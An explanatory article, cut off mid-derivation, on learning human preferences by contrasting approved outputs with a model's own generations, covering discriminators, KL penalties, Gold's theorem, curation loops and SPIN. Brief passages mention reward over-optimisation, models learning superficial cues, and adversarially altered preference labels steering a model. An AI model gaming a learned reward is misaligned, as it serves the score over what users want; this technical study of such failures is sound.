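# Learning human preferences from approved and generated samples in generative models

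## Generative models and the two kinds of example

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, video or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Chatbots and image generators are familiar cases. Users usually want more than resemblance, so developers add a later phase of training that draws on some record of human preference. One family of methods gets that record with fairly little work. It treats outputs that people have approved as positive examples and the model's own outputs as negative ones, so nobody has to compare or grade what the model produces. Researchers have published versions of this idea under the names self-play fine-tuning, adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning.

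Suppose an online crockery shop wants a language model to answer complaints. A customer writes that a teapot arrived in pieces and asks for her money back. The shop has a few thousand past replies to such complaints, all approved by a supervisor, and a model that can write any number of new ones.

### A model as a probability distribution

The teapot letter has no single correct reply. One clerk would apologise and refund at once, another would first ask for a photograph, and the supervisor might approve both. Lu (2026) likewise notes that there is no best picture of a horse, only a spectrum of plausible ones, and that a probability distribution describes such a spectrum. A generative model is such a distribution, written $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of the output $y$ given the prompt $x$. The parameters $\theta$ are the model's adjustable numbers. Sampling from the model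 means drawing one output at random according to these probabilities, so the shop can give the model the same letter ten times and get ten different replies.

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step a neural network takes in the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

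$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Even an ordinary reply has a tiny probability because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together; a hundred tokens at one half each come to about $10^{-30}$. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, points out a mismatch between how these models are trained and how they are used. During ordinary training, the network predicts each token from the true text before it, but in use it predicts from its own earlier tokens, which can lower quality. This mismatch is one reason to include a model's own outputs in its training.

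Diffusion models produce most of today's synthetic images and video. In training, a program mixes a real picture with more and more noise, and the network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure random noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over hundreds of steps. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Sampling from a diffusion model is easy, but the exact probability of a finished picture is usually too hard to compute.

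A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. The discriminator is a classifier, meaning a program that sorts its inputs into classes; it receives real and generated pictures and computes the probability that each is real. Training alternates between the two: one update improves the discriminator's sorting, and the next changes the generator so that its pictures get higher scores. In symbols, with $G$ for the generator, $D$ for the discriminator and $z$ for the random numbers, the pair play the game

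$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{real}}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. With unlimited networks the best discriminator's score depends only on how probable a picture is under each of the two distributions, and the game ends when the distributions coincide. Real networks have limits, and as Tewari notes, the alternation can be unstable or end in mode collapse, where the generator makes only a few sorts of picture. A GAN also has no formula for the probability of what it produces.

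### Training on approved examples

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a distribution to data: developers adjust $\theta$ until the training examples are as probable as possible under the model. (Diffusion models follow the rule approximately, by maximising a lower bound on that probability. GANs drop it.) Supervised fine-tuning applies the same rule to a language model that can already write, using pairs of a prompt and an approved reply. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

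$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of prompts and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution the example replies came from. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so each token adds its own term to the loss. A token the model gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and a token it gave probability 0.5 adds 0.7. The loss is lowest when $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$.

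For the shop, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the approved distribution, which consists of the replies its clerks write and the supervisor approves, weighted by how often they occur. The approved set, by contrast, contains every reply the supervisor would approve, including those no clerk has thought of writing. Maximum likelihood fits the model to the approved distribution, which gives almost no probability to an apology in verse, even though the supervisor might be delighted by one.

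### Rewards and the KL penalty

A reward is a number that rates an output, with higher numbers for better outputs. Sometimes an ordinary program can compute it, for instance by running tests on a piece of code. No such program can judge whether a letter is tactful, so developers train a second network to estimate how good an output is, and its score is called a learned reward. In reinforcement learning, the model samples outputs, the reward function scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make the high-scoring ones more probable. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy a given reply, reinforcement learning needs only a score for each reply the model writes.

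A learned reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, and developers seldom let a model chase it freely. They subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\Big]$$

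The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model puts more probability on replies that were unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model offers a refund in 20% of its replies, and the reward is 1 for a refund and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best trade-off is a model that offers a refund almost every time. With $\beta = 1$, the best model offers one in about 40% of replies, because raising the rate further would add more penalty than reward.

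### Setting approved outputs against the model's own

A developer samples outputs from the current model for the same prompts that the approved outputs answer, then trains a discriminator to tell the two kinds apart. The discriminator's score is the learned reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) apply this method to language models in *Right in the Right Way*. Their discriminator learns to output 1 for human-written text and 0 for the model's text, and it keeps training as the model changes. They multiply its score by the result of a separate check on the task, such as whether a bug fix passes its tests, so a failed answer scores zero even if it looks human-written. They also add a KL penalty.

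*GLARE* (2026), on forecasting social dynamics, groups one positive response with several from the current model and trains the discriminator to score the positive highest. The positive response is the continuation that occurred, which nobody endorsed, so "approved" applies only loosely. Chen and colleagues' self-play fine-tuning has no separate discriminator. The previous round's model generates the negatives, and the current round's model learns to favour human replies over them. The newly trained model then generates the negatives for the next round. *SPACE* (2025) keeps this loop but recasts each round as a binary classification of replies as human or synthetic.

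Much of the appeal is economic. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a contract for human comparisons worth about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones, and says a typical contract runs for about six weeks. Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, because they work best on outputs from the current model or a closely related one. Approved replies don't lose value in this way, so the shop can keep using the ones its supervisor approved years ago. Each new version of the model supplies new negatives for the cost of running it.

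People are less involved than the word "approved" suggests. According to Lambert, stronger models now write most of the example answers that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. Despite its title, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) took its main set of "expert demonstrations" from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. A person approved those answers only in the sense of choosing GPT-5.1 as the model to learn from.

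### Generated is not the same as rejected

Pairwise comparison, the usual way to record preferences, looks similar but carries different information. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an annotator picking the better of two answers, both generated by a language model. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that both answers may be wrong. A reward model trained on such pairs typically uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score does not change the probability.

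A rating grades a single output, for example from 1 to 5 or as a thumbs up or down. Ratings can show that two replies are both terrible, which a comparison between them cannot. Developers often discard this information by pairing a highly rated output with a lower-rated one and training on the pair.

In both comparisons and ratings, a person has read and judged the losing output. Usually no one has read a generated output that serves as a negative, so its label shows only where the text came from, not whether it is bad. The literature often blurs this distinction. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about how commuters travel in Southampton, labeling the reply from the training data "Chosen" and the model's reply "Rejected". The model's reply gives exact percentages for cars and public transport, while the other says it has no current data, so a careful reader might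 well have rejected the model's reply, but no one was asked to judge it. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the model's response is identical to the annotated one, so the same words are both positive and negative.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, show what a method looks like when it keeps the categories apart. They train a video generator against a discriminator-like reward, and they argue that a discriminator which sees only real and generated videos learns "realness": it can succeed by picking up on faint artefacts of the generator that no viewer would care about. So they add a third group, genuine videos that carry a label of low quality because, for instance, the motion is static or unstable. Writing $\ell$ for the reward model's score, they minimise

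$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(\ell_{\text{generated}} - \ell_{\text{good}})\big] + 0.5\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(\ell_{\text{poor}} - \ell_{\text{good}})\big], \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$$

Both terms raise the scores of good real videos. A model can't satisfy the second by spotting artefacts, since both of its videos are real. The formula has no term that compares generated videos with poor real ones, which seems right, because nobody has judged which is worse. In the shop's files, the counterpart of a poor real video would be a curt letter that a clerk wrote and the supervisor rejected, not a model's draft that nobody has read.

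An experiment by Wiliński and colleagues suggests that a discriminator can be good at telling two models' answers apart but much weaker at picking the better answers from one model. Given a random answer from GPT-5.1 and one from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, their discriminators scored GPT-5.1's higher about 83% of the time for replies meant for adults and 91% for replies meant for children. The team then drew sixteen answers per prompt from the smaller model, kept the one with the highest score, and had another AI model compare it with a random one of the rest. The judge preferred the high scorer in 58% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Part of the gap may arise because the sixteen answers were too similar, the explanation the team favours. Still, ranking answers from one source is a different skill from identifying the source, and the labels directly train only the skill of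 identifying the source.

### Three questions

Suppose a supervisor approves her clerks' letters without writing down why, and a discriminator is trained to tell these letters from letters a model generates. If the clerks always sign with a first name and the model never does, the discriminator can separate the two by signature alone. A model trained on the discriminator's score will then learn to sign with a first name, but it may not learn to be fair to customers.

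The model has to draw new outputs from the approved set, which is practically endless, but the shop's files hold only a few thousand of its members. A discriminator can score a reply, but the model has to write it first, and the model may almost never write the kind the supervisor would like best.

After training, the shop could look for the preference its model has learned in a thousand ordinary replies, or in the one reply with the highest score. The two may look nothing alike, especially since a learned score stops tracking what people want once it is pushed high enough, which is known as over-optimisation. An outsider who sees only the replies has to infer from them whether the model learned to treat customers well or to sound like the clerks.

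## Approved outputs as positive examples

An output counts as approved if a person wrote it as a model answer, picked it from several candidates, or endorsed it without comparing it to others, for example with a thumbs-up. Training uses all three kinds of output as positive examples, although they carry different information about preference.

Suppose a clerk writes a reply to the teapot letter and the supervisor approves it. Her approval means the reply is good enough to send, but not that it is better than other acceptable replies. The replies she sees depend on what the clerks know how to write and how busy they are. She may also recognise a better letter than any clerk could write, so their replies can fall well short of what she would like best.

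A pick from several drafts, like a pairwise comparison, shows only which one she liked best of those on offer. Researchers usually describe such picks with Luce's rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two candidates to $K$:

$$\Pr(\text{pick } y_k) = \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

A user who gives a thumbs-up is judging one output against their own standard, so a decent reply and a superb one get the same rating. A user who gives no rating may have disliked the reply or just closed the window. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also count editing and reposting as ways of expressing a preference. An edit is unusually informative because it pairs an approved version with the version the person wanted to change.

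In each case, the approved distribution depends on two things: how often a candidate comes up, $s(y)$, and how likely it is to win approval once it does, $a(y)$. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p_{\text{approved}}(y) = \frac{s(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} s(y')\,a(y')}$$

Suppose 70% of the shop's drafts offer a plain refund, 28% ask for a photograph first, and 2% offer a refund and a replacement teapot. The supervisor approves 80%, 50% and 100% of these, respectively. Plain refunds then make up 78% of the approved file, while replies offering a refund and a replacement make up less than 3%. A model that fits the file perfectly will match these proportions, so it will rarely write the reply she likes most. The file alone doesn't show whether a reply is rare because she dislikes it or because the clerks hardly ever write it. Telling these apart requires a record of the drafts she chose from.

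### What positive examples can establish

Even unlimited approved examples cannot answer some questions. E. Mark Gold proved a result of this kind in 1967. He treated a language as a set of strings and asked whether a learner could work out which set in a list of candidates its examples came from. His abstract distinguishes a "text", which presents every string in the language and nothing else, from an "informant", which presents strings and also tells the learner whether each one belongs. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the language in the limit if its guesses are always right from some finite point on.

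Gold proved that, for some quite simple families of languages, no learner can be guaranteed to eventually settle on the right language from positive examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, retell the proof with sets of integers, and the same argument works for refunds. Suppose the supervisor either approves refunds up to some cap, which could be any whole number of pounds, or has no cap. An adversary shows the learner approved letters with refunds up to £40. The learner must eventually guess a cap of £40, because that may be the truth and no larger refund may ever appear. The adversary then adds refunds of £41, waits for the learner to guess £41, and moves on to £42. If this never stops, the letters come from a supervisor with no cap, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

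If the learner also saw rejected letters, it could solve the problem by always guessing the first candidate on its list that fits every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one would eventually contradict some label. Approved letters alone can't rule out a candidate that includes every acceptable letter and some unacceptable ones.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, cite a 1988 result by Dana Angluin that an unidentifiable family of languages remains unidentifiable even if the examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution instead of chosen by an adversary. Many cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children, who hear few corrections, must have innate knowledge of language, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what exactly the theorem shows.

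Generating from the approved set is easier than the task Gold's learner faces, because a generative model only has to produce new members of the set, not identify it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite candidate languages, including lists where identification is impossible. In the refund example, the model can offer no more than the largest refund it has seen. Their general algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from far down the chain. After some finite time, the chain includes the true language and every candidate further down is a subset of it, so strings generated from those candidates are valid, though the algorithm gets no signal when this happens.

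### The price in breadth

Caution of this sort can leave out much of what people would approve. Approved letters with refunds up to £40 don't show whether £40 is the cap. If it is, a model that sometimes offers £50 is wrong, but if there is no cap, a model that never offers £50 misses valid letters. Kalavasis and colleagues prove more generally that if positive examples can't identify the languages on a list, no generator in a broad class, including next-token language models, can reliably reach the point of producing every unseen valid string and nothing invalid.

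Their proof uses Gold's problem. If such a generator existed, a learner could check whether it could produce any given string, which would supply the missing negative information and make identification possible after all. Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings doesn't help, at least for generators that eventually stop changing.

Adding strings from outside the language to the training data removes the obstacle for every countable list. But those strings must actually be outside the language, and a generated reply that nobody has read may belong to it. The standard is also strict, since a single invalid string counts as failure even if its probability is tiny.

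Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, replaced this all-or-nothing standard with a proportion. They order the strings of the true language and measure what fraction of the first $n$ the generator ever produces as $n$ grows. The original 2024 algorithm scores zero on some instances (*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, 2026). According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), the first guarantee for a better algorithm was one eighth. Later work raised it to one half, which is the best possible. Even a generator that knew the language might score only about one half, because it gets no credit for strings the adversary shows first.

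All of these guarantees assume that every valid string eventually appears among the examples, but no shop's files will contain every letter its supervisor would approve. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) shows that if the examples come from a part of the language with density $d$, the best guarantee is $d/2$. If the clerks write only a tenth of what the supervisor would approve, the guarantee is a twentieth.

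A model can also have good overall coverage and still miss a whole topic. For example, it might cover half of all the letters the supervisor would approve but none of those about engraved wedding china. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure coverage within every sufficiently large region. When the strings lie along a line, the best guaranteed coverage can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the list of candidate languages. When they lie in two or more dimensions, as they do when a program represents texts as vectors, there may be no single best generator, because doing as well as possible for one candidate language can mean doing worse for another. The designer then has to choose which language matters more.

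These theorems leave out anything the model learned before it was given the examples. A pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about complaint letters, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't object to using such regularities. But this earlier learning then provides information that the approved examples can't.

### Picking one of K, again and again

Supervised fine-tuning on the approved file would keep the supervisor's favourite reply at 3%, but repeated selection would raise its share. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each prompt, and the user can pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of these picks, so a later model may train on them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains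 a model on users' picks from its latest outputs.

In round $t$ the model $p_t$ generates $K$ candidates, a person picks one by Luce's rule, and the developer fits the next model to the picks by maximum likelihood. An output $y$ can turn up in any of the $K$ places, each with probability $p_t(y)$, and then has to beat $K-1$ rivals from the same model. If the retrained model fits the picks exactly, the update is

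$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_{K-1} \sim p_t}\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_j)}}\right]$$

Outputs with $H_t$ above 1 gain probability and the rest lose it. Since $H_t$ is always below $K$, picking from small sets limits how fast the model can change.

Suppose $K=2$ and a model writes a plain refund 90% of the time and a refund with a replacement 10% of the time. When the supervisor sees one of each, she picks the replacement three times in four. The replacement's share rises to 14.5% after one round, 51% after five, and 95% after ten. The plain refund's share falls toward zero, even though she preferred it in a quarter of the mixed pairs and might have approved it every time.

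As $K$ grows, $H_t(y)$ approaches $e^{r(y)}$ divided by its average under the current model. In this limit, the model after $t$ rounds is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. This model maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$, with the starting model as the reference. So the loop does preference optimisation without a reward model or negative examples, and each round weakens the penalty, whether or not the developer intends it.

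For any $K$ of two or more, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, so the loop improves fastest when its outputs differ most in reward, and it uses up that variation as it goes. In the limit the model produces only outputs with reward $r_*$, in the same relative proportions as at the start. (This requires the starting model to give them some probability in total.) Variety survives only among exact ties.

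The team tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Each round, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, a reward not designed to favour any class. This still reduced variety, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others and the class shares became more unequal.

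### Mixing in real data

The usual remedy is to add examples from a fixed reference distribution in every round. With a share $\alpha$ of reference data the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y)$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference when $\alpha$ exceeds $1 - 1/K$. With Midjourney's four candidates, this condition holds when more than three quarters of the data is reference data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiment a mix with two thirds real photographs kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and levelled off.

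Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow for people who disagree and choose inconsistently. They find the same threshold. When the share of reference data is above $1 - 1/K$, the loop settles on a single distribution, and a small change in the reward moves that distribution only a little. Without reference data, a small change can alter the outcome completely. For example, two equally good replies can coexist indefinitely, but if one is even slightly better, it eventually replaces the other.

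Reference data preserve stability and variety by keeping the model close to the reference, even in ways people would have liked to change. If half the shop's training data in each round come from the original mix, the replacement offer settles at about 17% of replies instead of taking over. That is closer to the 10% the clerks started with than to the supervisor's three-to-one preference.

### Biased, hostile and shifting choices

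In the work described so far, one group with a fixed preference selects the outputs. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner selects first and the public selects afterwards. If their preferences match fully, the model narrows to their shared favourites. If their preferences overlap partly, only the favourites they have in common survive. If they have none in common, the paper concludes that the owner decides what remains and the public chooses within it.

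That last result is hard to reconcile with the large-$K$ formula, in which each party's selection multiplies an output's probability by that party's $e^{r}$, so the order of the two selections doesn't matter. The owner's advantage may therefore depend on how the paper feeds the public's choices back into training. The narrowing looks more robust, since it follows from repeated selection alone.

Maliciously altering preference labels can steer a model away from what users prefer. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, altered a fifth of the preference labels in a CIFAR-10 experiment. When they chose which labels to alter deliberately, the model ended up generating mostly the classes users liked least. Altering labels at random did much less damage. Adding real photographs moved the class shares back towards those of the real data, but did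 not bring the model back in line with users' preferences.

Models also train on one another's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two such models and find conditions under which using more human-picked data for one model lowers that model's long-run alignment. The human-picked data changes the first model, whose outputs change the second, and the second model's outputs then become training data for the first.

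Wei and colleagues drop the assumption that preferences are fixed and model people as gradually coming to like what they are shown. Without reference data, any single output can then take over permanently if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and people's preferences. In their CIFAR-10 runs, a simulated public that initially liked aeroplanes ended up with a model that produced over 95% aeroplanes, while an initial preference for cats led to cats. The public is perfectly satisfied at such an endpoint, so a satisfaction survey could not show that a different starting point would have led to a different outcome.

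When 90% of the images in each round were real photographs, the classes ended up nearly equal from both starting points. The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. When a third of the training data came from a reference set weighted towards four at-risk classes, each of those classes stayed above the target of 8% of outputs. With an evenly balanced reference set, all four missed the target even when the set supplied half of the training data.

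### Stand-ins for human approval

In these CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers simulated human choices by computing rewards with image classifiers and applying choice rules of the kind their theorems assume. The results are good evidence that real networks, with limited data and imperfect training, roughly follow the equations. They can't show that people choose by Luce's rule or that their rewards stay stable from one round to the next.

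Language experiments often use a stronger model in place of a person, as Wiliński and colleagues did with GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues also did this in their work on self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). Their positive examples came from a subset of about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection made by having one copy of ChatGPT write the user's messages and another write the assistant's, although their paper describes the replies as human. The experiment thus trained a smaller model to favour ChatGPT's replies over its own. Human preference entered indirectly, through OpenAI's training of ChatGPT and the decisions of those who built and filtered the collection.

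This still supports the claim that self-play can pull a model towards a target distribution, but it is weaker evidence about learning from people. ChatGPT's replies share a recognisable style, whereas a few thousand clerks, supervisors and customers would vary, disagree and change their minds. Results from ChatGPT's replies may therefore overstate how well the method works on human data.

Changing the source of the training text can also change the result for reasons unrelated to approval. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on unfiltered text that several models generated with no prompts and no human selection. The small model's own text helped most. Text from a larger model of the same generation came next, ahead of text from Qwen3-8B, which is stronger but was trained differently. Text from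 a LLaMA model close in size to the small model helped least and often did harm. When a student model improves after training on a stronger model's replies, part of the reason may be that the two models are well matched. Human-written replies could work better or worse for the same student.

Model judges create another problem when they are also used to decide whether the training worked. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 150 preference judgements chosen because length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a written list of criteria, which is roughly chance or worse, and from 64% to 84% with one. Accuracy should be higher on ordinary cases, since these were chosen to be hard. But length, formatting and tone are also what a small model can most easily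 copy from a larger one, so a judge misled by them could score the imitation as an improvement that the shop's customers would never notice.

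## Generated outputs as negative examples

The shop's approved file contains no examples of the replies the shop's model writes too often, so a developer has to compare the file with the model's own outputs to find them. A discriminator makes this comparison, and its score follows an exact formula when it has enough data and a flexible enough network.

### The best discriminator

Take a single prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability of a reply under the approved distribution and $q(y)$ its probability under the model. The developer draws equal numbers of replies from both and trains the discriminator $D$ to maximise

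$$V(D) = \sum_y \big[\,p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log(1 - D(y))\,\big]$$

If the discriminator can give every reply its own score, the developer can maximise each reply's term separately. The derivative of that term is $p(y)/D(y) - q(y)/(1-D(y))$, which is zero when

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + q(y)}$$

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this for the discriminator in a GAN. The formula is also Bayes' rule: if someone shuffles the two piles of replies together and draws $y$, then $D^*(y)$ is the probability that it came from the approved pile. Dividing the score by one minus the score gives

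$$\frac{D^*(y)}{1 - D^*(y)} = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is the density ratio. If the developer draws $\nu$ generated replies for every approved one, $\nu q$ takes the place of $q$ in both formulas.

Suppose there are only four possible replies to the teapot letter, and the model tends to offer a voucher, though no approved letter offers one.

| Reply | Approved, $p$ | Model, $q$ | Score, $D^*$ | Ratio, $p/q$ | $q \times$ ratio |
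|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refund | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.714 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Photograph first | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Refund and replacement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Voucher | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column equals the first column of probabilities. A developer can therefore calculate the approved distribution from the model's distribution and the density ratio, and can get the ratio by training a classifier.

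The scores measure how far the model under-produces each reply relative to the approved file, not how good the reply is. Even if the refund with a replacement is the supervisor's favourite, it scores only 0.5 because the model already writes it as often as the clerks do. If the model instead wrote the four replies with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the scores would change even though the supervisor's opinions had not. The plain refund would drop from the highest score to the third, at 0.417, while the request for a photograph would rise to 0.75 and the replacement offer to 0.667. If the model matched the approved distribution exactly, every reply in the file would score 0.5, and the discriminator could do no better than guess.

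The voucher scores zero in both cases, whatever the supervisor thinks of vouchers, a problem that a later section takes up.

### Noise contrastive estimation

Statisticians were using a classifier to recover a distribution before GANs existed. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) wanted to fit models that give every output a positive number but don't ensure that the numbers add up to one. To turn these numbers into probabilities, one must divide them by their sum over all possible outputs, which usually takes too much computation. Maximum likelihood can't treat this sum as one more parameter, because shrinking it toward zero makes the data look ever more probable.

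Their solution was to generate artificial "noise" from a distribution $q$ with a known formula, and to train a classifier that has the model inside it:

$$D_\theta(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y) + \nu\,q(y)}$$

Since $q$ is fixed, training can improve the classifier only by improving $p_\theta$. Setting the constant too high no longer helps, because the classifier then labels noise as data. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the objective has a single maximum, at $p_\theta = p$, so the probabilities add up to one without a constraint that forces them to.

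The proof requires the noise to have nonzero probability wherever the data do. The classifier therefore cannot learn the relative frequency of approved replies that the model never produces. If the shop's model never offered a plain refund or asked for a photograph, for example, both replies would score 1, even if one were more common in the approved file.

The model also learns little from noise that looks nothing like the data, since the classifier can separate the two by some crude feature. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend using noise that resembles the data, and as much of it as the available computing power allows. If the noise matches the data exactly and the model's probabilities already add up to one, the mean squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times with ten. Resemblance is only a rule of thumb, however. *The Optimal Noise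 in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) shows that the most informative noise differs from the data distribution, though computing it requires access to the distribution one is trying to learn.

Fixed noise has a further weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that learning slows sharply once the model is roughly right about even a small part of the data, because the noise is by then too easy to spot. The natural remedy is to use the model's own latest outputs as the noise. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, worked out what happens if the developer copies the model into the noise distribution after every single training step. The average gradient is

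$$\nabla_\theta V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

This is half the gradient of maximum likelihood, so the method amounts to supervised fine-tuning at half the step size. When the copy equals the model, every output scores one half, and the generated outputs contribute half the sum of the changes in all the model's probabilities. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so the generated outputs do not affect the gradient.

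Negatives sampled from the current model add only sampling noise to the gradient. Generated outputs start to matter when the model trains for many steps against the same frozen copy and moves away from it. Each update then raises the likelihood of an approved reply with weight $1 - D_\theta(y)$ and lowers that of a generated reply with weight $D_\theta(y)$. Training therefore concentrates on replies the classifier still gets wrong, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives every approved reply the same weight, including those the model has already learned.

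### A model as its own discriminator

A language model can compute the probability of any reply, so it can serve as the classifier without a second network. One round of training goes like this:

1. The developer freezes a copy of the current model, $p_{\text{old}}$, and has it write a reply to each prompt in the approved file.
2. For each reply, approved or generated, the program adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the model in training and under the frozen copy, and subtracts: $s_\theta(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$.
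3. The logistic function turns this difference into a score, $D_\theta(y) = \sigma(s_\theta(y))$, which equals $p_\theta / (p_\theta + p_{\text{old}})$.
4. The training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to raise the scores of approved replies and lower those of generated ones.

At the start the two models agree, so $s_\theta$ is zero and every reply scores one half. The best possible classifier has $s_\theta = \log(p/p_{\text{old}})$, which the model can reach only when $p_\theta = p$. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states this result for image models, assuming unlimited network capacity. In the example with four replies, the model would begin at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) and end at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). The developer then samples from $p_\theta$ as from any language model.

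### The game behind SPIN

Chen and colleagues had derived a similar loss differently a year earlier. They describe SPIN as a game between a main player (the model in training) and an opponent (the model from the previous round, $p_t$).

The main player chooses a scoring function $f$ that gives approved replies $y$ higher scores than generated replies $y'$. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$$

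The logistic loss $\ell$ levels off once the gap in scores between approved and generated replies is large. Maximising the plain difference instead would not work, because training could widen it without limit by driving the scores of generated replies towards minus infinity.

The opponent then looks for a new model $\pi$ whose replies get high scores, with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from $p_t$. Its objective has an exact solution, which becomes visible when one merges the two terms:

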